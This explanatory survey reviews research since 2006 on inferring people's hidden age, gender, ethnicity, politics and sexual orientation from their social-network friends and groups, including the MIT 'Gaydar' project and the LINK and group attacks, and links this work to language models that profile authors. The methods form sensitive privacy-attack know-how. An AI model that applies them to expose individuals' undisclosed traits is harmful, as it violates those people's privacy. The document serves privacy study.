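# Inferring hidden age, gender and ethnicity from friends, and what it foretold about language models that read posts

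## Friends, similarity and hidden attributes

Attribute inference means predicting a fact about a person from data that does not state it. On social media, the fact is often age, gender or ethnicity, and the data is often a list of friends. Someone can leave the gender field of a profile blank, or make the whole profile private, and still appear in the friend lists of people who filled theirs in. Because friends tend to resemble one another, the details those people share are evidence about the person who hid their own.

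A hidden attribute is a fact that a person has not disclosed on a given service. An outsider can try to infer it from the friend graph, a network whose points are people and whose lines are the ties that they declare or that others can observe. Such graphs can be very large. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) mapped every active Facebook user in May 2011 and counted 721 million people and 68.7 billion friendships. The median user had 99 friends.

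Privacy researchers distinguish inferring hidden attributes from the better-known problem of identifying people in anonymous records. In *Privacy in Social Media*, Beigi and Liu (2018) define identity disclosure as an adversary matching a record in a released dataset to a real person, and attribute disclosure as an adversary learning something new about someone. An outsider who works from a friend list usually already knows whose profile it is and wants to infer a field that the person left empty.

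### Why friends resemble one another

Sociologists use the term homophily for the tendency of people with social ties to share an attribute more often than chance would produce. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed research going back to studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s and found the pattern in marriage, friendship, work and acquaintance. Race and ethnicity divide American networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one national survey, only 8% of adults with two or more confidants named a confidant of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would give. Gender ranks low partly because men and women are about equal in number and share households and families, which spreads them evenly over neighbourhoods and social classes.

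Homophily can come from preference or opportunity. In choice homophily, people befriend others similar to themselves because they find them easier to like, trust or understand. In induced homophily, schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods bring similar people together, and people make friends where they are. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, give the example of high school teachers, who are disproportionately women, and investment bankers, who are disproportionately men. If everyone in both professions chose friends among their colleagues without regard to gender, the friendships would still divide by gender. Friends can also grow alike by influencing each other, but that can be set aside here because it does not change anyone's age.

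Separating the two processes in real data is hard, because people partly choose the places that later limit their choices. Kossinets and Watts tried with unusually good data, combining a year of email logs from a large American university with course registrations and personal records. The logs covered 30,396 people and about 7.2 million messages, without the messages' contents. Very similar pairs formed new ties more readily than average. But new ties also formed overwhelmingly between people who already had a contact in common or shared a class or other group, and those circles were full of similar people because earlier ties had formed through the same mixture of preference and proximity. Kossinets and Watts concluded that a modest preference for similar people can grow into a striking pattern over many rounds.

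The balance between preference and opportunity also differs between groups. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance*, fitted a model to friendships in 84 American high schools. The model separates preference from opportunity by looking at how many friends students make in total. Students who care about having friends of their own race should make more friends when their race is easier to meet, and students who do not care should not. By this estimate, Asian students valued a friendship with someone of another race 90% as much as one with another Asian student, but in a school where half the students were Asian, over 90% of the people they met would also be Asian. White students showed no bias in whom they met but a stronger preference for their own race than Asian students did. These figures depend on the model, but the Asian estimates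 suggest that a friend list can reveal a person's ethnicity even when that person has little preference for friends of their own group.

Seven friends from one group are the same evidence about a person whether the person sought them out or sat next to them. The cause of homophily matters more for deciding which friends to count. If schools sort children by age, classmates reveal a person's age much better than colleagues do. This point appears in *Inferring Privacy Information From Social Networks* (He, Chu and Liu, 2006), one of the earliest papers on the subject.

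### Measuring the tendency

The usual measure is the homophily index, the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group. If the members of group $i$ have on average $s_i$ friends inside it and $d_i$ friends outside it, then

$$H_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i + d_i}.$$

Taken alone, the number means nothing. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, ask the reader to compare two groups that both have 96% of their friendships inside the group. One makes up 95% of the population, the other 5%. The large group is behaving almost exactly as it would if its members drew friends from a hat, while the small one is close to sealed off. So the index needs the group's population share, $w_i$, beside it. An adjusted version, which the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1958, measures how far a group has moved from random mixing towards complete separation:

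$$IH_i = \frac{H_i - w_i}{1 - w_i}.$$

Zero is random mixing and one is a group with no outside friends. The large group scores 0.2 and the small one about 0.96.

In one high school that Currarini and colleagues describe, 51% of the students were white and 38% were black, and both groups had 85% of their friendships within their own group. The index adjusted for group size is 0.69 for the white students and 0.76 for the black students. The school also had 13 Hispanic students, 5% of the total, but only 2% of their friendships were with one another, so guessing that a student was Hispanic because they had Hispanic friends would have worked badly there.

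A baseline for measuring homophily sometimes has to account for how many friends each group has, as well as its share of the population. On Facebook in 2011, 51.78% of women's friends were women. Active users included about 30 million fewer women than men, so comparing that figure with women's share of users would overstate their preference for their own gender. Women had more friends on average, 198 against 172, so a friendship followed at random led to a woman 51.56% of the time, only about a fifth of a percentage point less than the share among women's friends. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, found much the same in the Facebook networks of 97 American colleges, where the gender indices clustered around each gender's share of the students. They also caution that homophily can be statistically significant and still have little predictive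 power, which applies well beyond gender.

There is a larger literature on what these indices fail to capture. *Homophily in Complex Networks*, a 2025 tutorial, covers at least fifteen indices. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) reports that in simulated networks, where the strength of people's preference for their own group was known in advance, differences in group size and activity made the common indices, including Coleman's, deviate from it. This is a serious problem for a sociologist who wants to know what people prefer, but an outsider guessing at a hidden attribute needs a simpler measure of how much more often members of a group have friends in it than non-members do.

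### From ten friends to a probability

Bayes' rule turns that difference into a probability, and He and colleagues used it in this form. Suppose a person has $n$ friends who disclose their group, and $k$ of them belong to group A. Let $a$ be the chance that a friend of an A member is in A, and $b$ the chance that a friend of a non-member is in A. Then

$$P(A \mid k \text{ of } n) = \frac{P(A)\,a^k(1-a)^{n-k}}{P(A)\,a^k(1-a)^{n-k} + (1-P(A))\,b^k(1-b)^{n-k}}.$$

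Suppose groups A and B are the same size and 70% of ties stay inside a group, so $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.3. A person has ten friends who disclose their group, seven from A and three from B. Each friend from A multiplies the odds that the person belongs to A by 7/3, and each friend from B divides them by 7/3. The person has four more friends from A than from B, so the odds are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%.

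If only 52% of ties stay inside the group, the same friends each shift the odds by a factor of only 0.52/0.48, and the probability is about 58%. Gender was an even weaker signal on Facebook, where women made up 51.31% of men's friends and 51.78% of women's friends. With these figures in the formula, having seven women among ten friends raises the probability that a person is a woman from 50% to about 51%.

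For a rare attribute, one friend more or less can make the difference between an unlikely guess and a confident one. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and its members have 40% of their friends inside it, eight times what random mixing would give. Because friendships are mutual, roughly 3% of an outsider's friends belong to the group if everyone has about the same number of friends. A person with two group members among ten friends has four times the number expected under random mixing, and this pattern is about three and a half times as likely for a member as for a non-member. But there are nineteen non-members for every member, so the probability that this person belongs to the group is only about 15%. With three group members among ten friends, the probability rises to about 79%.

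All these figures overstate how certain the outsider should be. The formula multiplies the evidence from each friend as though the friends were independent of one another, given the person's own group. He and colleagues made this assumption openly, for simplicity. But friends often know one another. Among Facebook users with 100 friends, on average 14% of the pairs of friends were also friends with each other. Seven friends from one football team are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. If the ten friends in the 70% example carried only as much independent information as five, the probability would fall from 97% to about 84%. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, report that models with unrealistic independence assumptions push their probabilities towards 0 and 1. The best guess may well stay the same even when its probability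 is wrong. The formula also assumes that the friends who disclose their group are a fair sample of all the friends, which they may not be.

### Judging a guess

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, should be compared with a baseline. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, without looking at any personal data. In *To Join or Not to Join*, Zheleva and Getoor (2009) distinguished spammers from ordinary users on the bookmarking site BibSonomy with 94.0% accuracy, but 92.2% of the labelled users were spammers, so always guessing "spammer" would have been 92.2% accurate. In a Facebook network of first-year college students, predicting each student's gender from the majority gender among their friends was 50.2% accurate, against a baseline of 50.0%.

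Coverage is the share of people for whom a method makes a prediction. A method can raise its accuracy by skipping hard cases. Zheleva and Getoor predicted Flickr users' countries from the groups they had joined and were right 63.5% of the time. When they used only the most informative groups, accuracy rose to 83.6%, but the method covered only about half of the people with hidden countries.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every member scores higher than every non-member. The measure is useful for small groups, where accuracy can be misleading. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a method that predicts nobody belongs to it is 95% accurate but has an area of 0.5.

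### Three kinds of evidence

Every example so far infers hidden attributes from those that friends disclose. This requires no text, only a graph in which some people have filled in their profiles. Friends' attributes are informative partly because of homophily, people's tendency to befriend others like themselves. Another reason is monophily, some people's strong preference for friends from one group regardless of their own, which makes people resemble their friends' friends.

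Friends can also disclose a person's attributes in what they write, for example by mentioning an age in a birthday message or calling the person "she". This can happen even if the person has written nothing or never joined the service. The information a service can infer about a non-member from what its members share is known as a shadow profile.

Author profiling infers a writer's attributes from the writer's own text. A mention of final exams or a husband can reveal an attribute, and so can vocabulary and style, though less obviously. For years this meant training a separate classifier for each attribute on thousands of labelled authors. A language model, a large neural network trained on text, can answer a question about the author of a new post without this attribute-specific training.

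Research on inferring hidden attributes from friend lists began in 2006, well before language models could infer them from posts. It might have anticipated those models in three ways. First, the mechanism could be the same, with a model that reads posts using the resemblance between friends or something that works just like it. Second, the privacy findings could be the same even if the mechanism is not. For instance, withholding a fact might still do little to hide it, and other people's disclosures might still expose someone who makes none. Third, the defences could be the same, in which case findings about hiding friendships and adding false ones would predict how well people can protect themselves by anonymisation, which means removing or rewriting the parts of a text that reveal its author's identity or attributes.

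## Friend lists and groups expose hidden profiles, 2006 to 2010

### What a private profile left visible

Users of early social networking sites who set a profile to private expected its contents to stay hidden from strangers. *You Are Who You Know* (Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues, 2010) described almost all the privacy mechanisms of the time as access control, in which users specify who can view the things they upload. Access control does not stop strangers from working out hidden information from the rest of the site.

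In 2008, Facebook sorted users into networks, such as those for a university or region, and by default the members of a network could see one another's profiles and friend lists. Anyone could join a regional network. When Mislove and colleagues used a program to copy the pages of two networks that year, about 30% of users had made their profiles private, but only about 5% had hidden their friend lists.

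Hiding a friend list on Facebook gave only partial protection. Each friendship appeared in both people's lists, so, as Zheleva and Getoor pointed out, an outsider could still find the person's name in the public lists of their friends. Group memberships were even harder to hide, because a public group displayed all its members and neither Facebook nor Flickr let users keep their names off the list.

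### A real network with an invented attribute

In 2006 He and colleagues tested how much such ties could reveal. They had a real friend graph from the blogging site LiveJournal, with 66,766 profiles and about four million friend links, but no real attribute for the people in it, so they invented one. Their program started from people whom nobody had listed as a friend and followed the links outwards, giving each new person a "yes" or a "no" that matched the previous person's with a fixed probability. This let them set the influence strength, their term for the probability that a friend of someone with the attribute also has it.

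To guess one person's value, they built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts depend on which others, with that person at the root. Each branch started at one of the person's friends and continued through friends of friends until it reached someone who had disclosed the attribute. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the person's value from the disclosed ones.

When 30% of people had the attribute, always guessing "no" was right 70% of the time. The Bayesian network did no better when influence strength was also 30%, because friends were then no more alike than strangers. When influence strength was 90%, the network was right 95% of the time.

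The more worrying result for privacy was that hiding people's values at random reduced accuracy only slightly. At an influence strength of 70%, accuracy was 84.6% when nine in ten people disclosed the attribute and 81.5% when only one in ten did. He and colleagues found this counterintuitive and explained it by the number of friends people have. In their calculations for a person with ten friends, hiding the values of two to eight of those friends changed the estimated probability by less than 0.1 in 70% to 90% of cases.

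This is less surprising given how often friends match. With these settings, a person has the attribute 70% of the time when a given friend has it, and lacks it about 87% of the time when that friend lacks it. Copying one friend's value would therefore be right about 82% of the time. The first friend who discloses provides most of the gain over the baseline, so accuracy changes little if the others hide their values.

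These results depend on the resemblance between friends that He and colleagues simulated. Their program spread the attribute along friend links with one fixed probability for every tie, which is close to what the inference method assumes. The experiment shows what an attacker could do if friends resembled one another that strongly and evenly. It was still unknown whether real friends do for a given attribute.

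### Politics in Dallas and sexual orientation at MIT

In 2008, Jack Lindamood and Murat Kantarcioglu of the University of Texas at Dallas studied a real attribute. *Predicting Interests of People on Online Social Networks*, by Agarwal, Rambow and Bhardwaj, describes their work as a modified naive Bayes method for inferring undisclosed information on Facebook, tested on a single attribute with an unclear amount of training data. Naive Bayes multiplies the evidence from each friend as though the friends were independent.

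In a fuller account, *Inferring Private Information Using Social Network Data*, Lindamood, Heatherly and colleagues (2009) copied over 167,000 profiles and 3 million friend links from Facebook's Dallas/Fort Worth network and kept the roughly 35,000 users who called themselves conservative or liberal. They ran five trials, each time training on half of these users and testing on the other half. A classifier that used only friend links, with weights that depended on how similar the two people's profiles were, predicted political affiliation correctly 71.6% of the time. One that used only profile details was right 79.4% of the time, and an average of the two reached 79.7%. Friend links therefore added almost nothing once the attacker had the rest of the profile, but if a user had closed the profile, the links might be all that was left. The results table has no baseline, which makes the 71.6%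 hard to judge.

Two MIT students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, had by then chosen to study a far more sensitive attribute, sexual orientation, using Facebook friends. The study began as a project for a 2007 class on internet law and ethics, and First Monday published it in *Volume 14, Number 10* (2009). It used 4,080 profiles from Facebook's MIT network. Marcus (2009), in *‘Too much information’*, explains that the students belonged to this network, so settings that hid friend lists from outsiders did not stop them.

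They found that the percentage of friends who were gay men was between 3 and 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men. The abstract, quoted by the data-visualisation site FlowingData, describes a logistic regression, a formula that turns this percentage into a probability. According to *Project ‘Gaydar’* (Johnson, 2009), the *Boston Globe* article that made the project famous, the students trained their program on 1,544 men who gave their orientation as straight, 21 as bisexual and 33 as gay. The approach worked much less well for lesbians and for bisexual men and women.

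The students then ran the program on 947 men who had not stated their orientation. They could check its predictions only for ten men whom they privately knew to be gay, and it predicted all ten correctly. This result measures only how often the program recognises gay men, and the sample was small. It was also probably favourable, because men whom two fellow students knew to be gay may well have had more openly gay friends than other gay men at MIT.

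The check doesn't show how many straight men the program labelled gay, a serious problem that a columnist raised in *‘Boston Globe’ Discovers 2007 MIT Project* (2009), published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Only about 2% of the men in the training data identified as gay. If the same were true of the 947, about 20 of them would be gay. A program that found all 20 and wrongly flagged just 5% of the others would also flag about 46 straight men, so seven in ten of its positive predictions would be false. Nobody knows the real error rate. Hal Abelson, who taught the class, told ABC News in *'Gaydar' on Facebook* that classroom limitations had kept the project from meeting rigorous scientific standards, though he thought it showed that "information about me isn't just about me".

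### Comparing the attacks

Zheleva and Getoor ran a much more systematic comparison, on four sites. From Flickr they took 9,179 users in 55 countries and tried to infer the country. Their Facebook data covered all 1,598 first-year students at a small college, all of whom gave a gender and 965 of whom gave political views under six labels. They also used 2,632 dogs in seven breed categories from Dogster, where owners make profiles for their dogs, and 31,715 BibSonomy users, whom they tried to sort into spammers and others. Zheleva and Getoor hid the attribute of a random half of the users, predicted it, and repeated this five times. They counted an attack as successful only if it beat the baseline by more than the variation between trials.

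The simplest attack, friend majority, assigns a person the value most common among the friends who disclose theirs. Collective classification starts the same way, then recalculates each hidden value over several rounds, using both the values friends disclose and its own earlier guesses for the friends who don't.

For each value of the attribute, the block attack calculates how often people with that value link to people with every other value. It then assigns the hidden person the value whose linking pattern is closest to their own. In principle, this can work even if people mostly befriend members of other groups, as long as they do so consistently.

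LINK classifies users by who their friends are, without using the friends' attributes. It represents the friend graph as a table with a row and a column for every user, with a 1 where two users are friends and a 0 elsewhere. LINK trains an ordinary classifier on the rows of users who disclosed the attribute, and the classifier learns what friendship with each particular user suggests. For example, friendship with one student might count towards "female". The classifier then predicts the attribute for users who hid it, based on their rows.

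Two further attacks use groups. The first treats all members of a group as friends of one another and then runs LINK. On Flickr this raised the average user's number of friends from 142 to 7,239, out of a possible 9,178, so the ties became much less informative. The second gives the classifier one column per group instead of one per friend. The Facebook data contained no groups, so Zheleva and Getoor counted people who shared a favourite book, film or musician as a group. On BibSonomy they did the same with the tags that users attached to bookmarks.

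Many groups are useless for a given attribute, and the group attack can filter them by their entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group's disclosing members who have value $i$. A group whose members all come from one country has an entropy of zero. If 90% come from one country and 10% from another, the entropy is 0.47, just inside the cutoff of 0.5 that worked best on Flickr. Groups there with low entropy included "Beautiful NC", whose name gives the place away, and "::PONX::", whose name does not. It turned out to be the title of a Mexican magazine, and it helped Zheleva and Getoor conclude that a user who claimed to be from all over the world was most likely from Mexico.

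The table gives the accuracy of each attack when half the profiles were private.

| Attack | Flickr: country | Facebook: gender | Facebook: politics | Dogster: breed type | BibSonomy: spammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% | 28.6% | 92.2% |
| Friend majority | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Collective classification | 28.6% | 50.4% | 56.3% | – | – |
| Block | 8.8% | 49.1% | 6.1% | – | – |
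| LINK | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% | – | – |
| Groupmates as friends, then LINK | 46.3% | 51.8% | 57.1% | 60.2% | – |
| Groups | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% | 65.5% | 94.0% |
| Groups, about half of users covered | 83.6% | 77.2% | 46.6% | 82.0% | 96.0% |

Friend majority, the most obvious way to use homophily, mostly failed. It beat the baseline by 0.7 percentage points on Flickr, 0.2 for gender and 1.1 for political views. Collective classification did no better, because its extra evidence was guesses based on the same weak signal. Among the first-year students, 49.9% of friendships joined two people of the same gender, which is what random mixing would produce. On Flickr, only 23.5% of links joined people from the same country.

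LINK did far better on gender, at 68.6%, using the same friendships. It can work when friend majority fails because some people have friends mostly of one gender, whatever their own. On Flickr, where it had to choose among 55 countries, LINK doubled the baseline. Zheleva and Getoor considered this fairly good news for privacy, since an attacker who used LINK would still be wrong almost half the time. That seems too optimistic given how many countries there were to choose from.

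The group attack was the strongest on every attribute except political views. It still reached 63.4% accuracy when most Flickr profiles were private, and He and colleagues had found similar robustness with their invented attribute. Adding friend links to the groups brought no significant improvement. Filtering out the mixed groups raised accuracy on Flickr but reduced coverage. The tradeoff was steeper on Dogster, with 88.9% accuracy for about 15% of the dogs. An attacker who wants a list of people from a certain country can use only the confident predictions, though one who wants to know about a particular person may get no answer.

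None of the attacks reliably predicted political views. LINK's 58.1% was not significantly above the baseline, and the group attack fell well below it. Zheleva and Getoor suggested that first-year students' tastes in books and music may have little to do with their politics, and that the students may have shared too few favourites. The Dallas researchers did much better with profile details, but they had 35,000 users instead of 965 and left out everyone who was neither liberal nor conservative. This made the task easier because moderates and others outside those two groups are the hardest to classify.

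All the figures in the table need caution, because people who withhold a fact may differ from those who disclose it. Zheleva and Getoor hid attributes that people had disclosed. Their example of the difference is age, which young people tend to publish and older people to keep to themselves. A classifier that learns only from people who disclose their age would then see too few older users to recognise them well. Lindamood and colleagues also tested on people who had disclosed the answer. The MIT project did make predictions about men who had withheld the answer, so it could check few of those predictions.

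### Affinity and communities

Mislove and colleagues offered a way to tell in advance which attributes friends might give away. They called it affinity. For an attribute $a$, let $S_a$ be the share of friend links that join two people with the same value. Let $E_a$ be the share expected if people's values had nothing to do with their friendships, which is the chance that two randomly chosen people match. If $T_i$ people have value $i$, and $U$ is the total number of people, then

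$$A_a = \frac{S_a}{E_a}, \qquad E_a = \frac{\sum_i T_i(T_i-1)}{U(U-1)}.$$

An affinity of 1 means that friends match no more often than strangers.

The formula explains why guessing from the majority of friends failed for the college students in Zheleva and Getoor's data. Gender has an affinity of about 1. Political views have an affinity of only about 1.05, because 40.3% of friendships matched and two random students would match 38.3% of the time.

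Mislove and colleagues measured higher values in their own data from two Facebook networks. At Rice University, they matched users by name to the student and alumni directories, so the correct answers did not depend on what people had put on Facebook. Affinity among Rice undergraduates was 4.49 for residential college (a dormitory with its own dining hall and social life), 2.33 for major and 1.97 for year of entry. Among graduate students, it was 9.71 for department and 1.79 for year of entry, the lowest value they reported. In the New Orleans network, which had 63,731 readable profiles, affinity was 1.86 for political views, 2.87 for hometown and 53.2 for high school.

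The residential colleges are an especially clear example of induced homophily. Rice assigns undergraduates to colleges at random, so students in the same college had no more in common at first than any other students. They became friends by living and eating together.

A high affinity does not guarantee that an attacker can find the group. Undergraduates' majors had a higher affinity than their years of entry, yet Mislove and colleagues could infer the year and not the major. They also measured modularity, which is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected if links ignored the groups. It was 0.384 for colleges, 0.259 for years and 0.055 for majors. Affinity is roughly the ratio of the same two shares, so the two measures together give an estimate of each share. By that estimate, about half of undergraduate friendships were between students in the same college, about half were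 between students in the same year, and only about a tenth were between students with the same major. A tenth is more than twice what chance would give, but it means most of a student's friends were in other subjects.

Mislove and colleagues searched for communities, sets of people with many links among themselves and few to anyone else, rather than looking only at a person's direct friends. They gave the program a seed of users who had disclosed an attribute, and it inferred that attribute for the other users. In the first version, the seed includes some users with each value of the attribute, say 20% of the students in each college. The program puts seed users who share a value in one cluster, then runs an existing algorithm that merges clusters into communities.

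The second version needs seeds from only one group. It starts with those people as the community $A$ and calls everyone else $B$. At each step it adds whichever person most increases

$$C = \frac{e_{AA}}{e_{AA}+e_{AB}} - \frac{e_A}{e_A+e_B},$$

and it stops when nobody would increase it further. Here $e_{AA}$ is the number of links inside the community and $e_{AB}$ the number that leave it. The totals $e_A$ and $e_B$ count the links that touch each side. The first fraction is the share of the community's links that stay inside, and the second is the share that would stay inside in a random graph. Subtracting the second matters because the first reaches its maximum when the community has swallowed the entire network. Older algorithms without this correction often did exactly that when Mislove and colleagues asked them for a year group.

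With 20% of a residential college's members as seeds, the second version found over 80% of the other members, and over 95% of the people it returned belonged to the college. It also inferred undergraduates' year of entry well once 20% to 30% of a year's students were known, and did better for first-year and second-year students than for older ones. Among graduate students, knowing 20% was enough to infer the departments of most of the rest but not their year of entry, perhaps because graduate students mix more across years. None of these early studies came closer to inferring age than year of entry, and none tried to infer ethnicity.

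Mislove and colleagues report over 80% accuracy when 20% of users disclose their attributes. For the first version of the method, the 80% refers to a normalised mutual information score above 0.8, not the share of people whose attribute the program got right. This score measures how closely two ways of dividing people into groups agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for individual colleges are easier to interpret and no less striking.

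The New Orleans data were a harder test, and closer to what an outsider would face, because the attributes were whatever users had chosen to type in. Mislove and colleagues looked at 7,203 groups of at least 15 people who shared some profile entry, and only 92 of the groups scored above 0.2 on the community measure. They did not expect some entries, such as "sex: female", to form a community. Given a quarter of the members of each of the 92 groups as seeds, the program found about 75% of the rest, but only 35% of the people it returned had listed the attribute. The true figure may be higher, since Mislove and colleagues counted anyone the program returned who had left the field blank as a mistake.

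Friends also predicted some attributes better than others on a travel site. Agarwal and colleagues studied 181 of its members and found that friend links helped most in predicting hobbies that over half of them shared, and hardly at all in predicting rare ones.

Mislove and colleagues concluded that users who want to keep an attribute private must hide their friend lists as well as the attribute itself. But on a site where friendships are mutual, each friendship also appears on the friend's list, which the user can't hide.

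## Age, gender and ethnicity: what friends reveal about each, since 2010

It was unclear how LINK, an early attack, had inferred the gender of 68.6% of the college students in Zheleva and Getoor's data, since those students' friendships were almost perfectly mixed by gender.

Later researchers studied gender and age far more than ethnicity. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies that inferred personal attributes from online traces of any kind. Gender featured in 241 of them and age in 157, but ethnicity or race in only 20. Most of the studies used the person's own words. On social media, 123 studies inferred gender from language and eight used network data.

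### Age

In *Homophily and Latent Attribute Inference*, Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths (2012) classified Twitter users by gender, age and political affiliation. They first used each user's own profile and posts, then added those of the user's friends. The features included frequent words, hashtags and measures of popularity, so the friends did not have to state their age. Adding friends significantly raised accuracy for age and political affiliation, on which friends were moderately or strongly alike. Al Zamal and colleagues reported no such gain for gender.

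They also found that friends' data alone outperformed the user's own data alone. For gender the margin was tiny, 80.02% against 79.50% according to Hinds and Joinson. Even so, a user who deleted every post would have been no harder to classify, as long as their friends kept their own posts.

Although users' friends are so mixed in gender, the classifier reached 80% for gender because it used what the friends wrote, not how many of them were women. It could have learned, for example, that women's contacts discuss different things from men's contacts, even if both groups include equally many women.

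Two other Twitter studies in the review suggest that friends and language are overlapping sources of evidence. Jurgens and colleagues inferred users' gender with 80% accuracy from the messages other people sent them. They suggested that people who talk to each other look for common ground and disclose similar things in return. Bamman and colleagues found that users whose vocabulary led a classifier to misclassify their gender tended to have more members of the other gender in their networks, perhaps because people adapt their language to their friends.

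Using phone records, Park and colleagues found that nine-year-olds and teenagers of 14 to 18 sent most of their text messages to people of their own age. They also had a recognisable pattern of contact with people of their parents' age, which faded as they grew older. Averaging the ages of a person's contacts would therefore be a poor way to guess that person's age. If a 15-year-old texts eight classmates of 15 and two parents of 45, the contacts' average age is 21, but their most common age is 15.

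The number and gender mix of a person's contacts can also indicate age. Dong and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 35 had more contacts, of both genders, while people over 35 had fewer contacts, mostly of their own gender. An outsider could use that pattern even if none of the contacts had disclosed an age, but only to tell broad age groups apart.

Most researchers have settled for predicting age in broad groups, typically 13 to 17, 18 to 24, 25 to 35 and everyone older. Hinds and Joinson found only 15 studies that predicted age as a number, one of them on the Slovak social network Pokec. They considered the categories a serious weakness for adults over 30. Accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because a method can look better simply by using fewer or wider categories.

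### Ethnicity

Race and ethnicity divide American friendships more sharply than age does, so friends should reveal race and ethnicity at least as well as they reveal age. Stanford News reported that both race and age are easy to infer accurately from friends, but gave no figures (*Stanford researchers find that friends of friends reveal hidden online traits*, 2018).

In the school that Currarini and colleagues described, 51% of students were white and 38% were black, and both groups had 85% of their friendships inside their own group. At most 15% of white students' friends were therefore black, so a given friend was at least 5.7 times as likely to be black if the student was black as if the student was white. As a rough estimate, one black friend raises the probability that a student from one of these two groups is black from 43% to at least 81%. A second black friend raises it to about 96%,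 if the two friends are independent evidence.

The ground truth here is good because students gave their own race in a survey, whether or not they would have disclosed it online. But this is a calculation from homophily, and the study did not try to predict anyone's hidden ethnicity. Few studies have predicted ethnicity from friends. Of the 20 studies of ethnicity or race in Hinds and Joinson's review, eleven used language, seven used names and only two used network data.

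Majority voting also needs friends who have disclosed their ethnicity, and many people never state it on a profile. But a friend list contains names and often photographs, so an attacker could guess each friend's ethnicity from these and use the guesses as evidence about the person. Errors in the guesses would weaken the inference, and it would work worst for groups whose names are common in other groups.

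Researchers who take their correct answers from people who declare an attribute may make the task look too easy. Hinds and Joinson cite an experiment in which Cohen and Ruths inferred political orientation from Twitter posts rather than friends. Accuracy was 91% for politicians and 84% for users who stated their politics in their profiles, but only 68% for users who often mentioned politics without declaring a side. People who declare their ethnicity could also be easier to classify, for instance if they have more friends within their group.

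### Gender and monophily

Gender homophily was weak in the college networks that Altenburger and Ugander studied. That could mean that nearly everyone had a mixed set of friends, or that some students had mostly male friends and others mostly female friends, and these preferences cancelled out.

The Facebook data, from September 2005, covered 100 American colleges. Altenburger and Ugander left out three colleges where over 98% of the students were women. At the other 97, they removed the students who had not given a gender, 8.4% on average. They then compared the variation in students' friendships with the variation expected by chance.

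Suppose a student has $d$ friends, and each is of the student's own gender with probability $h$. If $h$ is the same for every student of that gender, the number of same-gender friends follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $d$ tosses of a biased coin, with variance $d\,h(1-h)$. In the alternative model, each student has a personal probability, which varies around the average $h$ with variance $\phi\,h(1-h)$. The variance in the number of same-gender friends is then

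$$\text{Var} = d\,h(1-h)\,[1+(d-1)\phi].$$

The parameter $\phi$ measures overdispersion, the variation beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 when all students of one gender have the same preference, and 1 when every student has friends of only one gender.

At Amherst College, which had 1,015 women and 1,017 men in the data, $\phi$ was 0.04 for both genders, which means that personal preferences had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. For a student with 76 friends, close to the average across the colleges, the variance is four times what chance would give. The variation was significantly greater than chance at all 97 colleges, and $\phi$ had no visible relationship to the share of women at a college.

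Altenburger and Ugander called this pattern monophily, or "love of one". Its consequence is in the title of the final version of their study, *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (2018).

### Why friends of friends are informative

As an extreme example, suppose half the population are women. Half of all people have friends who are 80% women, the other half have friends who are 20% women, and a person's own gender is unrelated to which half they are in.

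If Sam's gender is hidden and eight of Sam's ten friends are women, Sam probably belongs to the half with mostly female friends. But that half contains as many men as women, so the probability that Sam is a woman is still 50%.

Suppose that one of Sam's friends, Alex, has friends who are 80% women. Sam is one of those friends, so the probability that Sam is a woman is 80%, whatever Alex's own gender. A friend like Alex is four times as likely to befriend any given woman as any given man, so each such friend multiplies the odds by four. Three of them make the odds 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%, if they choose their friends independently. A friend whose friends are 20% women divides the odds by four, so two friends like Alex and one of this kind make the probability 80% again.

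Real preferences are much weaker. When the genders are equally common and average preferences are balanced, two randomly chosen friends of the same person share a gender with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\phi}{2}.$$

In the example $\phi$ is 0.36, and the probability is 68%. With Amherst's $\phi$ of 0.04 it is 52%, so a single friend of a friend provides almost no evidence. The inference works because people have many friends. A friend whose friends are 60% women multiplies the odds that a person is a woman by only 1.5, but if such friends outnumber those whose friends are 60% men by ten, the odds reach about 58 to 1. This figure would be lower if the friends know one another, because their choices are then less independent.

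### LINK as a two-step method

A one-step method, such as friend majority, infers a person's gender from the genders of their friends, and a two-step method infers it from the genders of their friends' friends. Altenburger and Ugander showed that LINK gets its information from friends' friends, even though its only input is a person's list of friends.

They derived this for a version of LINK that uses naive Bayes. Let $d_{i,F}$ and $d_{i,M}$ be the numbers of women and men among friend $i$'s friends, counting only people who have disclosed their gender. Let $n_F$ and $n_M$ be the total numbers of women and men who have disclosed it. In a network where each person knows only a small fraction of the others, the score for a person is approximately

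$$C + \sum_{i \in \text{friends}} \log\left(\frac{d_{i,F}+1}{d_{i,M}+1}\cdot\frac{n_M}{n_F}\right),$$

where $C$ is the same for everyone. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the person is a woman. Adding 1 to each count avoids dividing by zero and makes the method cautious about friends with little data. If the genders are equally common, a friend with eight women and two men among their disclosing friends multiplies the odds by three, not four.

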